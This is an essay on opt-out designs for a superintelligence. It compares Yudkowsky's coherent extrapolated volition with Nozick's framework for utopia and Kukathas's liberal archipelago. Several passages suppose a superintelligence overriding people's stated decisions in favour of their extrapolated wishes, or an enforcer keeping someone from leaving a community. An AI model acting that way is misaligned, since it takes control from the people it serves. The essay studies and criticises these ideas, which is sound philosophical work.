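# Nozick's framework for utopia and archipelago models as opt-out designs for superintelligence

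## What is an opt-out design for a superintelligence?

An opt-out design for a superintelligence is a set of rules that lets people leave a society that a very powerful AI runs on their behalf, and live by the values they hold now. Some AI researchers have proposed that such an AI should act on what people would want if they were wiser. Political philosophers have described worlds of voluntary communities that any member may leave, which offer a template for people who would rather not be governed by what a wiser version of themselves would want.

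A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every intellectual task. None exists as of December 2026, but the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) writes in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build one. METR, an organisation that informs the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, has assessed the pace of that work at one leading developer in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

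### What people would want if they were wiser

Anyone who can make a superintelligence reliably pursue a goal must still choose the goal. Literal obedience is a poor choice because people ask for things by mistake. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has followed his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. His later, plainer restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade.

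Yudkowsky then extends the idea from boxes to the future of humanity. The AI would model each living person's mind in whatever detail it needed, and estimate what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the kind of person they wish to be, and had grown up further in the company of other people.

The wish to be a better person matters most and is the easiest to dispute. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even if Fred now says otherwise.

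After extrapolating everyone's wishes, the AI would act where they agree. Yudkowsky calls this agreement coherence, and it depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them. A weak, confused preference in 60 per cent of humanity might count for less than a strong, clear one in 10 per cent. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent things than to bring them about. If people's distant future selves turned out to prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow, the AI should not impose cheesecake on anyone, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where wishes don't agree, it should leave matters alone. In an example from the later restatement, nearly everyone turns out to want protection from a murderous machine but no two people agree on pizza toppings, so the AI stops the machine and lets people order their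 own pizza.

People's idealized values are what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and an idealized-value order is a society that an AI runs on those values. The scheme is attractive because its builders don't impose their own morality on the future. Ancient Greeks who had written their morality into a superintelligence would have made glorious death in battle the purpose of the future, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to suppose that today's programmers are so much wiser that they should write in theirs. He does not think the scheme is safe to attempt early. In the restatement, he advises against it for anyone's first AI and reserves it for builders who already trust their ability to align a superintelligence with a very complicated target.

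### Grounds for refusing

Yudkowsky expected people to dislike the result. He points out that an American of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, and he is certain that something in a better future will horrify people alive now. A person can agree with him and still not want to live in that future. This is the reason for an opt-out that assumes the least, because it holds even if the AI has made no mistake.

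Other grounds concern the AI's right to act. Decades before anyone proposed extrapolating volitions by machine, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described in *Two Concepts of Liberty* how rulers come to speak for a "real" self that their subjects do not recognise. Berlin grants that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal they would pursue if they were more enlightened, but he objects to telling them that they have therefore chosen it. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses. Doing so frees the ruler to ignore what the actual person wants.

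The charge applies to only part of Yudkowsky's scheme. He does not claim that an AI acting on extrapolated wishes has moral authority, and he says that nobody has to change their opinion to match it. Between human beings, he holds, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter. He thinks the case is different for a being with vastly greater power and foresight: a genie that grants Fred a fatal wish because he dismissed the warning has come close to murdering him. A person's present decision therefore counts for something, but the predictable horror of their later self may outweigh it, so someone who disagrees can keep their opinion and still be overruled. Berlin separates the question "How far does government interfere with me?" from the question "Who governs me?", and an AI that interferes very little could still be a bad answer to the second.

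A dissenter may also be outvoted. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity formed one block and 20 per cent another, the larger block might vote to disenfranchise the smaller, and that nothing in his design rules this out. He came to regard his rules about coherence as provisional, because he thought a strong enough majority should be able to rewrite the starting rules without compromising. The later restatement adds a check, an up-or-down vote based on the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project, but a dissenter who had no part in building the AI gets no such vote.

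How many dissenters would remain after extrapolation depends on why people disagree. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object that Yudkowsky attributes humanity's moral disagreements to misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. They single out a thought experiment in which religious extremists and an atheist, each about to build a superintelligence, reason their way to the same advice. They think people hold the detailed, particular morality of their culture, feel its local parts as strongly as its widely shared parts, and live together because courts, legislatures and customs settle their conflicts. Yudkowsky partly answers this objection. He thinks it unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory, and he allows that extrapolation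 may show that humanity wants nothing in common, in which case the AI should stop. His scheme therefore needs only partial agreement. But partial agreement strong enough for a superintelligence to act on still leaves some dissenters, and if Leibo and colleagues are right about why people disagree, more reflection will not change their minds.

It is also unclear whether better information leads to better wishes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI might align with, from literal instructions to moral values. One is what a person would want if rational and informed. He notes that someone must apply a corrective filter to people's actual preferences and, following Hume, that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim, including harm to oneself or others. Yudkowsky tries to address this by also extrapolating the wish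 to be a better person, which adds to the filter and gives people more to reject. He admits that the choice of filter matters, because handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision that the programmers make.

The example of Fred and his box shows a drawback that opt-outs have even when their defenders are right to want them. A person who refuses to live under idealized values may be making the kind of mistake the AI could have prevented, and may be making it on behalf of children who never refused anything.

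### Two designs that are easy to confuse

Writers who propose voluntary communities for an age of superintelligence have one of two arrangements in mind, and often do not say which.

In one design, the whole order is a framework of common rules under which communities form and people move between them. The AI's aim is to maintain this framework, not to work out what humanity would want if it were wiser, and people find their own way to a good life inside it. MacAskill means this arrangement when he mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" and the blogger Scott Alexander's similar "Archipelago". In a meta-utopia, many communities pursue different visions of the good life, anyone may leave, and no one may impose a vision on others. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, proposes aligning civilisation with an ecosystem of self-governing cultures rather than with a single idea of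 the perfect society. He thinks meta-utopia is the closest thing to a consensus about a good future among the communities that write most about one, such as AI alignment researchers and effective altruists. This is his reading of the literature, not a survey, and it covers a small circle of people.

In the other, the idealized-value order is the default and most people live in it, but those who reject it may live under the framework instead. Strictly speaking, only this is an opt-out design, because where the framework is the whole order, there is no idealized-value order to opt out of.

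The two arrangements differ in how they treat a child whose parents never think about the matter. If the framework is the whole order, the child belongs to the parents' community, and the AI's role is to make sure the child can leave one day. If the framework is the way out, the child grows up under the AI's judgement of what people would want for children. The arrangements also fail in different ways. The first may abandon people to bad communities for the sake of choice, and the second may give the order that people want to leave control over the terms of leaving.

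*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) combines separate utopias with extrapolated volition. ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". An AI would derive each person's utopia from their extrapolated wishes, so the proposal offers no opt-out to someone who objects to the extrapolation itself.

In 2004 a correspondent made a request of this kind to Yudkowsky, uneasy that the extrapolated wishes of a majority could coerce particular people. Yudkowsky asked whether a small minority's idea of an inalienable right should have power over those who do not share it, and the correspondent answered that the minority wanted power only over themselves. Yudkowsky would not build this protection in from the beginning. He argued that an AI that starts from humanity as a whole can later hand everything over to individuals, if extrapolated humanity favours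 that. If the AI starts from separate individuals, no one has the standing to change the rules by which they interact, so a programmer's error in those rules would be locked in and later generations could not undo it.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when the framework is the whole order, because the builders must then get the common rules right at the first attempt. It has less force when the framework is only a way out of a default order, because that order can keep revising itself and only the exits need to be permanent. But his reasoning also raises a difficulty for permanent exits. If the programmers write in a right to leave, they settle one moral question for all of humanity, which he would count as taking over the world. If they don't, the right lasts only as long as the extrapolated majority supports it, and the people who need it most are those whom that majority overrules.

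### Leaving, complaining, and being able to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard names, exit and voice, to the two ways people can respond to an organisation that displeases them. Exit is leaving, as when a parent moves a child to another school. Voice is trying to change the organisation from within, as when the parent complains to the head teacher. Leibo and colleagues favour voice when they urge societies to keep the losers of each decision about a shared AI engaged. Opt-out designs rely on exit, which suits people who expect to keep losing.

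A person has formal exit when nothing forbids leaving, and effective exit when she also has the knowledge, the means and somewhere to go. A young woman in a strict religious colony has formal exit if no law keeps her there. She has effective exit if she has also heard how people live elsewhere, has some savings, and knows a town that will take her in. The difference matters because defenders of voluntary communities treat staying as a kind of consent. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a lecture about the power of digital platforms, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that a decision to stay gives a ruler authority only if the person had reasonable alternatives, and that for most people, leaving the digital world altogether would mean giving up too much. He also raises an objection that would apply even if leaving were easy. People who appeal to exit assume that the trouble with power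 is interference, and they overlook people's interest in standing as equals and governing themselves together.

Knowledge is the condition that a community can remove most quietly. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book on governance beyond the nation state, therefore treats knowledge of other communities as a right that members cannot sign away. Even someone who joined a community as a voluntary slave would keep the right to basic education and to see how others live, so voluntary slavery in the full sense is impossible. An idealized-value order might also have trouble meeting this condition. Yudkowsky wants its background rules to be few and easy to learn, but he also guesses that an AI that argued with people or displayed its reasoning would harm them. People inside such an order would not hear the AI's case for its actions before deciding whether to leave.

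### Who protects those who leave

People can leave an ordinary country by crossing a border into another one, but no place is beyond the reach of a superintelligence unless the superintelligence holds back or something equally powerful makes it hold back. Those who leave need protection from the order they left and from one another. Ramsahoye's version of the framework must guarantee that individuals can move and that groups can found new communities, and it must restrain expansionist cultures. He allows for intervention to dismantle a community that traps its members, and for excluding or even eliminating expansionist cultures if defences against them prove too weak.

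A party able to do all that is the framework's enforcer, and it has power over everyone, including people who never wanted to opt out. The central question about opt-out designs is who the enforcer should be, and whether it can enforce the framework without imposing contestable values of its own. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), identifies the framework with a minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), describes a society of many communities whose authority rests on their members' freedom to leave, and whose central government has very little power to correct how any community lives.

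Even the simplest rule, that anyone may leave, requires someone to decide who has that right. Yudkowsky raises the case of infants, whose wishes, if extrapolated without reference to anyone else's, might not include growing up into human adults. An enforcer has to decide at what age a child may leave, whether departing parents may take the child with them, and what to do when a person with dementia asks to stay behind.

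## What is Nozick's framework for utopia, and does the argument for it hold?

Robert Nozick (1938–2002) was an American philosopher who held that people have rights nobody may violate, even to make society better. He concluded that only a minimal state is legitimate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains. He argues for this in the first two parts of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In the last part, a single chapter, he tries to reach the same minimal state without relying on rights. He worries that a state that only protects people is too dull to inspire anyone, and replies that it is the best setting for everyone's utopia at once.

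Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that readers who reject Nozick's theory of rights would still have to answer this argument. This matters for opt-out designs because, if the argument works, an enforcer could uphold the framework without taking sides on what rights people have.

### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick starts from the ordinary idea that a utopia is the best of all possible worlds, and asks whom it is best for. Different people are unlikely to choose the same world, so he builds a model in which each person can look for the one that is best for them.

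Suppose you can create any world by imagining it, along with the people who live in it with you. Everyone you imagine has the same power, so they can stay in your world or leave for one they imagine, whose inhabitants also have this power. If they leave, your world continues without them, and you can leave it too. A world is stable if everyone stays because nobody in it can imagine a better world to live in.

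Nozick calls a world an association if all its inhabitants may leave for any other world they can imagine, as long as people may leave that world just as freely. He calls a world an "east-berlin" if some of its inhabitants may not leave for some of the associations they can imagine.

The freedom to leave already prevents a good deal of exploitation. If you imagined a world in which you were an absolute monarch living off everyone else's work, your subjects would be better off in the same world without you, so they would imagine that world and move there, leaving you with no one to rule. The same would happen to a ruling clique. In general, if an association is stable, no smaller group of its members could all do better by setting up on their own. This is closely related to the core in game theory, which is the set of ways to divide goods that no group could improve on for all its members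 using only what the group already has.

The framework has a loophole, because you could imagine subjects who want nothing more than to be your slaves and so would never leave. Nozick closes it with a rule that nobody may imagine a world if they know its description guarantees, logically or causally, that its inhabitants will want above all to live in it. He allows descriptions that have this effect without the imaginer's knowledge, reasoning that people can't exploit what they don't know.

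### What an association will offer you

Nozick then compares associations to firms competing for workers. No association will admit someone who would take more from its members than she gives them, and rival associations will bid for anyone who would benefit them.

Suppose Mira, a nurse, would add 10 units of benefit to a fishing village and 7 to a farming commune. The commune will offer her at most 7, because its members would lose by offering more. The village can attract her by offering slightly more than 7, which leaves it almost 3. If a second village would also gain 10, the two will outbid each other until she receives about 10. In the model there is always a second village, because Mira can imagine as many as she likes. Nozick concludes that in a stable association each person receives their marginal contribution, the difference their presence makes to the others.

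These units measure what the other members give up for Mira, and she may value what she receives much more highly. Living among friends may mean a great deal to her without their giving up anything. For this reason Nozick thinks nobody would choose to be a "queen bee" in a world of admiring inferiors. He expects people to prefer company whose talents are equal to their own but different. He also allows an association to divide things by another principle, such as equal shares, if every member accepts it. Anyone who doesn't will move to a world of people who agree with them.

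Mira's position is much weaker outside the model. If there is only one village and one commune, she gets a little over 7 units instead of 10. If she already lives in the village and would lose 2 units by moving to the commune, the village can cut her share to just over 5 before she has reason to leave. If she would lose 7 by moving, she can't bargain at all. Someone who would add only 1 unit to any community can't expect more than 1 from any of them, unless people are generous. A superintelligence that did most of the useful work would put many people in that position, because they would have little to offer a community except their company.

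### From the model to the real world

What corresponds to the model in the real world, in Nozick's view, is a wide range of communities that people can join if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. He calls this arrangement the framework, and he lists four ways in which it falls short of the model:

- We can't create the people we would like to live with. There may not be enough people who want the same kind of community as you.
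- Real communities affect one another. They need to defend themselves and to settle their disputes, whereas an association in the model can affect another only by attracting its members.
- It costs something to find out what other communities are like, and to move to one.
- Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they don't leave.

The model needs no enforcer because nobody can stop anyone else from leaving by imagining another world. In the real world, someone has to enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick gives this job to a central authority that would also stop communities from seizing one another's people or property and judge disputes they can't settle peacefully. He writes little about how to control an authority powerful enough to do this, saying he has nothing special to add to existing work on federations and checks and balances.

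He also warns against assuming that the closest possible copy of the model is the best arrangement. If some of the model's conditions can't be met, a society that meets all the others might be worse than one that departs further from the model. So even if the model describes an ideal, he needs separate arguments for the framework.

### Why many communities and not one

One argument is that people differ. Nozick gives a list that includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Casey Stengel, Emma Goldman, the Buddha and "you, and your parents", and asks the reader to describe the society that would be best for all of them, including whether it would be rural or urban and whether it would have marriage, private property or religion. He finds it incredible that there is one best answer. He can accept that some lives are objectively better than others, because it is enough for his argument that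 the best lives for different people are too different for a single community, or that many very different lives are equally good.

People who value the same things may still disagree about how much each matters. A community can't have all good things at once, and there is little reason to think everyone would want the same balance of, say, security and adventure. Several communities with different mixtures would let more people get close to the balance they want.

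In his remaining argument, Nozick assumes for the sake of argument that one kind of society is best for everyone, and asks how we could find it. A design device produces a single plan for the best society, which people then build. A filter device starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. The framework is a filter in which people try out communities, then leave or modify the ones they find defective. Some communities collapse, and people copy the ones that do well. Designers need to know what the best society looks like, whereas people who build a filter may need to know only some of what they want to avoid. Nozick asks us to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us.

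These arguments for filters are weak against an order that a superintelligence bases on people's idealized values. Nozick doubts that any group could draw up a blueprint for beings as complex as themselves, but a superintelligence would be designing for beings much simpler than itself. He also insists that people must try out ideas, not just simulate them on a computer, but an AI that could model people's minds as Yudkowsky proposes might compare a million communities before anyone moved.

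The arguments from people's differences and from conflicting goods are stronger, but they don't rule out an AI that designs a different community for each kind of person and assigns people to them. Nozick gives the reason to refuse that arrangement later in the chapter, where he says that the character of communities is too important for anyone to settle it for anyone else. That is a moral claim about who should decide, so a better-informed planner doesn't weaken it.

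### What communities may do to their members

The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it needn't be. A community may ban books, regulate sex, hold all property in common or interfere with its members' lives for their own good, because people can agree to restrictions that a government would have no right to impose on them. Nozick thinks it's possible that no community would choose to be libertarian.

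Nozick holds that a nation must let people opt out of compulsory sharing, yet a small communist community may tell members to share or leave. He thinks the difference is that members of a small community live face to face, so they can't ignore a nonconformist as they could one on the other side of the country. They may also own their land jointly, which would give them the right to make rules for it. He admits that he can't resolve the cases in between, such as a village whose majority wants to ban offensive behaviour on public streets, and he gives no size at which a community becomes a nation. If ten million people left an idealized-value order together and founded a communist society, an enforcer would have to decide whether its dissenters may keep their earnings and stay.

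Communities can also change after people have joined them. Nozick concedes that it is more reasonable to tell newcomers not to join a community they dislike than to tell members to leave it, because a member of thirty years has friends and roots there. His remedy is to let people insist, when they join, on a contract that pays them compensation if the community departs from an agreed structure. They can use the money to leave. This helps adults who think ahead, but not people who grew up in the community. Nozick raises the problem of children's ability to leave but does not solve it.

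Contracts can also take away people's ability to leave. Nozick believes a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. *Farewell to Westphalia* rules this out by making some rights impossible to sign away. People may even contract out of Nozick's voluntary framework altogether, and if everybody did so, it would stop operating until the next generation came of age.

Nozick does accept some lock-in. He asks whether a framework that nobody could ever make compulsory would repeat the mistake of older utopian writers, who fixed the shape of society in advance. He answers that people should fix only that the framework is voluntary and leave its details open to improvement. Different regions might even try slightly different versions and learn from one another. This meets part of Yudkowsky's worry that the first programmers' errors would become permanent. But "voluntary" has more than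 one meaning. Nozick thinks a voluntary framework lets people sign away their right to leave, while others would say that this makes it less voluntary. Whoever fixes the rule has to choose between these meanings.

### Who would refuse the framework

Nozick expects people with very different ideals to support the framework, and he sorts utopians by what they want for everyone else. Existential utopians want a certain kind of community to exist for those who like it, and they can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionary utopians want everyone to join their kind of community, but only by persuasion. They can support the framework too, though they won't especially admire the variety. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force everyone into one pattern, and they will oppose the framework for as long as anyone disagrees with them.

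In *Stability and Utopia*, Fowler (1980) applies to Nozick's theory an old jibe about Darwin's *Origin of Species*, that its good parts weren't new and its new parts weren't good. One of his objections is that people who don't want a minimal state around their community can choose the community but not the framework, so they see the minimal state as "forcing its ideals on them".

Bader accepts that the framework overrides some people's wishes but denies that it excludes imperialists. They can have a community that follows their own principles in everything, as long as they don't force it on others. He distinguishes self-regarding preferences, which are about the community you live in, from preferences about how other people live or which framework everyone should live under. Everyone's self-regarding preferences can in principle be satisfied at once, but preferences of the second kind can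 clash in ways that no arrangement could resolve. He argues that if utopia has to be best for each person, only self-regarding preferences can count. He thinks this gives Nozick a reason to stop imperialists that doesn't rely on any moral theory.

This is a good answer to someone who wants to dominate others, but preferences about other people also include compassion. Suppose you are happy in your own community but know that parents in the next valley beat their children, and that everyone there thinks they should. Your wish that they would stop is about other people, so Bader's test excludes it, just as it excludes a wish to rule them. You may still argue with them and take in anyone who leaves. The framework can be a reasonable compromise between people who disagree about such cases, but it favours those who think neighbours shouldn't intervene.

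### What does "stable" mean?

Nozick's argument depends on stable worlds, which are hard to define. On the simple definition, a world is stable if nobody in it can imagine a better one. Nozick adds that the better world must be one they believe would last. Without this condition, a world where people live well could count as unstable because someone in it can imagine a world where everyone waits on them, even though everyone else would leave that world at once. But a world that lasts is a stable world, so the definition is circular.

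Nozick noticed this and wrote that the circular definition "won't do", but he didn't find a satisfactory replacement. Bader thinks the circle is harmless because we can unpack it step by step. A world is stable if nobody in it prefers another world, or if every world that someone in it prefers is unstable. A world is unstable if somebody in it prefers a stable world, whose stability we then check in the same way. This chain may never end, but Bader doesn't regard that as a problem.

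Suppose Ann and Ben can live together by the sea or in the mountains, and either would be better than living alone. Ann prefers the sea and Ben prefers the mountains. On the circular definition, each arrangement is stable if the other isn't. We can therefore call either one stable and the other unstable, and the definition gives us no way to choose.

With three people it can lead to a contradiction. Ann, Ben and Cat are looking for flats that hold two people each. Ann would most like to live with Ben, Ben with Cat, and Cat with Ann, and all of them would rather have either flatmate than live alone. Suppose Ann and Ben's flat is stable. Then Cat and Ann's flat is unstable, because Ann prefers the stable one with Ben. Ben and Cat's flat is then stable, because Ben has his first choice and the flat Cat would prefer, with Ann, is unstable. But Ben prefers living with Cat, so Ann and Ben's flat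 is unstable. If we instead assume that it is unstable, the same reasoning shows that it is stable.

A terrible place can also pass the circular test. Suppose the miners in a camp all hate it and would much rather live in a village with a doctor. Without a doctor, the village would be as bad as the camp, and the only available doctor prefers the city, where everyone is content and nobody wants more miners. The village therefore wouldn't last, so the miners' wish to live there doesn't count, and the camp is stable. Nobody forces the miners to stay, and moving is free. Bader holds that a community is a utopia exactly when it is stable without coercion or moving costs, so the camp would be a utopia although nobody in it thinks it good.

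The extra condition causes this problem. If nobody in a world can imagine a better one, then nobody in it can imagine a better one that would last, so every world that passes the simple test also passes the circular test. The only worlds the extra condition adds are ones that somebody would rather leave. A defender could reply that the camp is the best world the miners can keep going. That may be true, but then a "utopia" can be a bad world, as long as its members can't sustain a better one.

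It is better to drop the condition, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) does in its account of Nozick's argument. A world is then stable if its members judge it the best possible. But there may be no stable worlds under this definition. Neither of Ann and Ben's homes is stable, nor is any of the three flats. Nozick gives an example in which the total benefit a community produces is the square of its membership, and members share it equally. Ten members get 10 units each and eleven get 11 each, so people will always leave for a bigger community.

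Bader offers a defence of Nozick's framework that doesn't require perfect stability. Even if nobody ever reaches the best possible world, the framework leaves room for any improvement people might want to make in their own communities. This is a sensible practical defence, but it is much weaker than the claim that everyone can have the best world they can imagine.

Whichever definition we use, a stable world may look appalling from outside. Nozick says that the principle everyone in some world accepts "might be quite atrocious". An opt-out design allows this partly on purpose, because an outsider who could reject communities for being atrocious would have the power that dissenters want to escape. But stability then shows at most that people want to stay, and that may be a mistake.

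### Does the argument lead to a minimal state?

Nozick says the framework is equivalent to the minimal state, and Bader looks for an argument that would support this claim. Bader calls a framework a meta-utopia if every community operating in it is a utopia for its members. A state that does more than the minimum, for instance by requiring every community to hold elections, rules out a community that somebody might think best. So the minimal state is the most extensive state that could, in principle, let everyone live in their own utopia, whatever they turned out to want.

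Bader shows that this argument sets only an upper limit on the state, and gives no reason to have a minimal state rather than a weaker one or none at all. It also leaves out much of what Nozick wants the state to do. The enforcer has to stop communities from seizing one another's assets, but nothing in the argument settles who owns what. Nozick needs his theory of rights for that, so the enforcer would have to take sides on property after all.

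Bader finds nothing in the argument from stability that forbids murder or brainwashing. Stability depends on the wishes of the people in a world, so an enforcer could make every community stable by killing everyone who is dissatisfied or brainwashing them into loving their communities. He adds that the argument doesn't forbid forcing people into a community they would have chosen if they weren't weak-willed. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition would give an AI similar grounds for overruling someone, so the argument would give dissenters little protection against the reasoning they want to escape.

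The best reply to the brainwashing objection extends a rule from Nozick's own model, that nobody may design people so that they will want to stay. In the real world, the same rule would forbid the enforcer to shape people's wishes to keep them content. But Nozick adopts the rule both because such wishes seem intuitively wrong and because they spoil his result. A ban on manipulating real people would be a moral rule, so the argument would no longer avoid relying on one. The rule is also harder to apply to a superintelligence than to a person, because it covers only effects that the imaginer knows about, and a superintelligence might be able to predict how almost everything it did would change what people want.

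Nozick's two arguments also imply different rules about leaving a community. Suppose a man promises to stay in a monastery for ten years in return for his education, and loses his faith after three. By Nozick's theory of rights, the monastery may hold him to the contract. By the argument from stability, as Bader reads it, the monastery is no longer his utopia, and keeping him there is coercion. Designers of an opt-out have to choose between these rules, because someone who leaves a community will often owe it something.

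A weaker claim is that the minimal state is the best means of getting many people close to their utopia. Bader replies that this depends on the facts, and that a larger state might sometimes do better. When moving cost Mira 2 units, the village could push her share down from 7 to 5. A grant for moving expenses would undo that, but a minimal state can't tax people to fund one. Nozick also rejects compulsory information programmes and waiting periods for adults who want to join a new community, though either might save some of them from a bad mistake.

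Bader concludes that the chapter works best as extra support for a minimal state that readers already accept on the basis of rights. He still thinks well of the framework, and in an article for general readers (Bader 2026) he presents it as a reply to people who accuse liberalism of having only a negative programme.

Whether a superintelligent enforcer relies on rights or results could determine whether it lets people leave a community. Suppose Mira wants to move to the commune, but she is the only nurse available, the village would collapse without her, and fifty people there think it is the best place they could live. As Bader observes of cases like this, an enforcer that aimed to put as many people as possible in their utopia would have a reason to make her stay. It would let her go only if it treated her right to leave as a limit on what it may do, even when keeping her would make more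 people happy.

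## How does Kukathas's liberal archipelago differ?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas treats the right to leave as a limit on every authority and the basis of a free society. In *The liberal archipelago* (2003), he pictures society as a sea of mutual toleration with many islands, each a community with its own rules, which may be harsh. The society is free if people can form islands and move between them.

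### From conscience to the freedom to leave

Fagan (2006) explains in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* that Kukathas rejects the view, held by many liberals, that communities are valuable because they help people choose how to live. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, who holds this view, argues that people need a culture to have meaningful options, and that liberals should oppose communities that stop their members from questioning tradition. Kukathas argues that many cultures place no value on personal autonomy, and that even people who do value it owe much of what they cherish to whim or accident.

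Kukathas starts from conscience, which he considers the most important human motive. He thinks it wrong to make people live in ways they can't accept in good conscience, however they came by their beliefs and whether or not they have considered other ways of life.

People often need company to live by their beliefs, so freedom of conscience leads to freedom of association. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, points out that freedom of association is useful even to people who have no interest in freedom. An association's members may set rules and enforce them on one another. But if they could hold a member against her will, she would no longer be free to choose her associates, so freedom of association implies a freedom to leave. Kukathas calls this "the right to repudiate authority". He thinks it is the only fundamental right a person has against her community, and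 that she can't give it up.

Kukathas had already argued in *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992) that cultural groups have no rights of their own. Groups form and change with political circumstances, and leaders and ordinary members often want different things. On his view, if a colony's elders ask the police to bring back a runaway, they can't claim that the colony has a right to survive.

### Why authority doesn't depend on justice

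For Kukathas, a community's authority rests on its members' acquiescence, meaning that they go along with it. Consent would be too strict a test, because few people ever agreed to the customs they grew up with. He illustrates this with Fatima, whose main role in her village is to be a wife and mother. Nobody forbids her to leave, though she may not know she could. Kukathas says she is free, because she has not rejected the life she leads.

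People disagree about justice, often for reasons of conscience, so Kukathas doesn't make a community's authority depend on whether it is just. If only just communities had authority, someone would need the power to judge every community by a single theory of justice, and could then force that theory on people who reject it. In *Cultural toleration* (1997), he complains that liberals who tolerate only communities that meet liberal standards give toleration no weight of its own.

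Kukathas (2001) addresses the worst consequences of this view by imagining two societies. Both accept that nobody may start using force against another person or their property, but they disagree about where this principle applies.

In the Federation of Liberty, the principle governs relations between communities. As long as a community leaves its neighbours alone, they may not invade it, however it treats its members. They may broadcast radio programmes to those members, but the community may block the signal. Kukathas admits that every community in the Federation could be illiberal, and that some might keep slaves. Nobody has to return a slave who escapes. A slave may also appoint an outsider to rescue him, but would-be rescuers may not search a community to find out who wants their help.

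In the Union of Liberty, the principle protects everyone, and outsiders may intervene wherever people have lost liberties they didn't explicitly give up. This requires one official interpretation of liberty and a court with the final say. Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture that court, which would leave dissenters without recourse. He points out that the most libertarian constitution in history, evidently the American one, coexisted with slavery.

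Kukathas says that libertarians must choose between the Union and the Federation, and he prefers the Federation because no authority in it has the last word. Lester, a libertarian philosopher, replies that Kukathas has no clear theory of liberty and hasn't shown that protecting it everywhere requires a single legal system. Baccarini and Perhat (2021) argue in *Living According to Conscience* that rulers who abuse their power in a constitutional state violate its founding values, and its courts can use those values against them. This also counts against Kukathas's preference, because a slave in the Union could appeal to its principles, but a slave in the Federation could not, since its rules are working as intended even when they allow slavery.

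### Kukathas and Nozick compared

Nozick and Kukathas both allow communities to be as strict as their members will accept, but they disagree about the following:

- **The basis of the order.** Nozick relies on individual rights, including rights to property, and adds the argument from stable worlds. Kukathas relies on toleration between people whose consciences differ. If a community splits, Nozick can ask who owns the land and what the members signed. Kukathas says that no fundamental right settles the terms, because the two sides disagree about what is right.
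- **What the central authority may do.** Nozick's has all the powers of a minimal state. In 1992 Kukathas wanted a ban on slavery and physical coercion inside communities. In the Federation he gives that up, although he still holds that no community has the right to keep anyone.
- **Whether there is one authority.** Nozick's minimal state is a single authority. Kukathas describes competing and overlapping jurisdictions, none of them superior to the rest. A reviewer for Mises Review, in *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), notes that he has anarchist sympathies but doesn't rule out any role for a state.
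- **Members' rights inside a community.** Nozick protects people's rights wherever they live, unless they give them up, and he lets them give up nearly everything. Kukathas protects only the right to leave, but doesn't let people give it up.

Nozick's theory of rights would let the monastery hold the man to his ten-year promise even though he has lost his faith. Kukathas's theory would require the monastery to let him leave at once, but would allow it to treat him in ways he never agreed to while he stays.

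The disagreement about a single authority matters most for an opt-out design. A superintelligence strong enough to protect every community from every other would be the kind of power Kukathas refuses to create, even to stop slavery. A designer could borrow his rule that people may always leave, but would have to enforce it with a power Kukathas distrusts.

### How much must a right to leave contain?

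Kukathas's critics agree that people should be free to leave their groups, but they think this freedom requires more than nobody stopping them. In *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994), the legal philosopher Leslie Green argues that minority groups have minorities of their own, such as dissenters within a church, who need rights against the group as much as the group needs rights against the majority. Leaving a religion or culture is painful and risky, so being able to leave doesn't show that someone stayed voluntarily. Green adds that we don't excuse a government for violating its citizens' rights because they are free to emigrate.

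Someone who leaves a religious colony in Canada still lives in Canada, with the same language and courts, so leaving a community is usually easier than leaving a country. Kukathas relied on something like this in 1992, when he wrote that people have a substantial freedom to leave only if a wider society is open to them. But his archipelago has no wider society around the islands, and his theory doesn't oblige any island to admit anyone. If an opt-out exists beside an idealized-value order, that order could admit people who leave the opt-out, but some of them would be returning to the place they wanted to escape.

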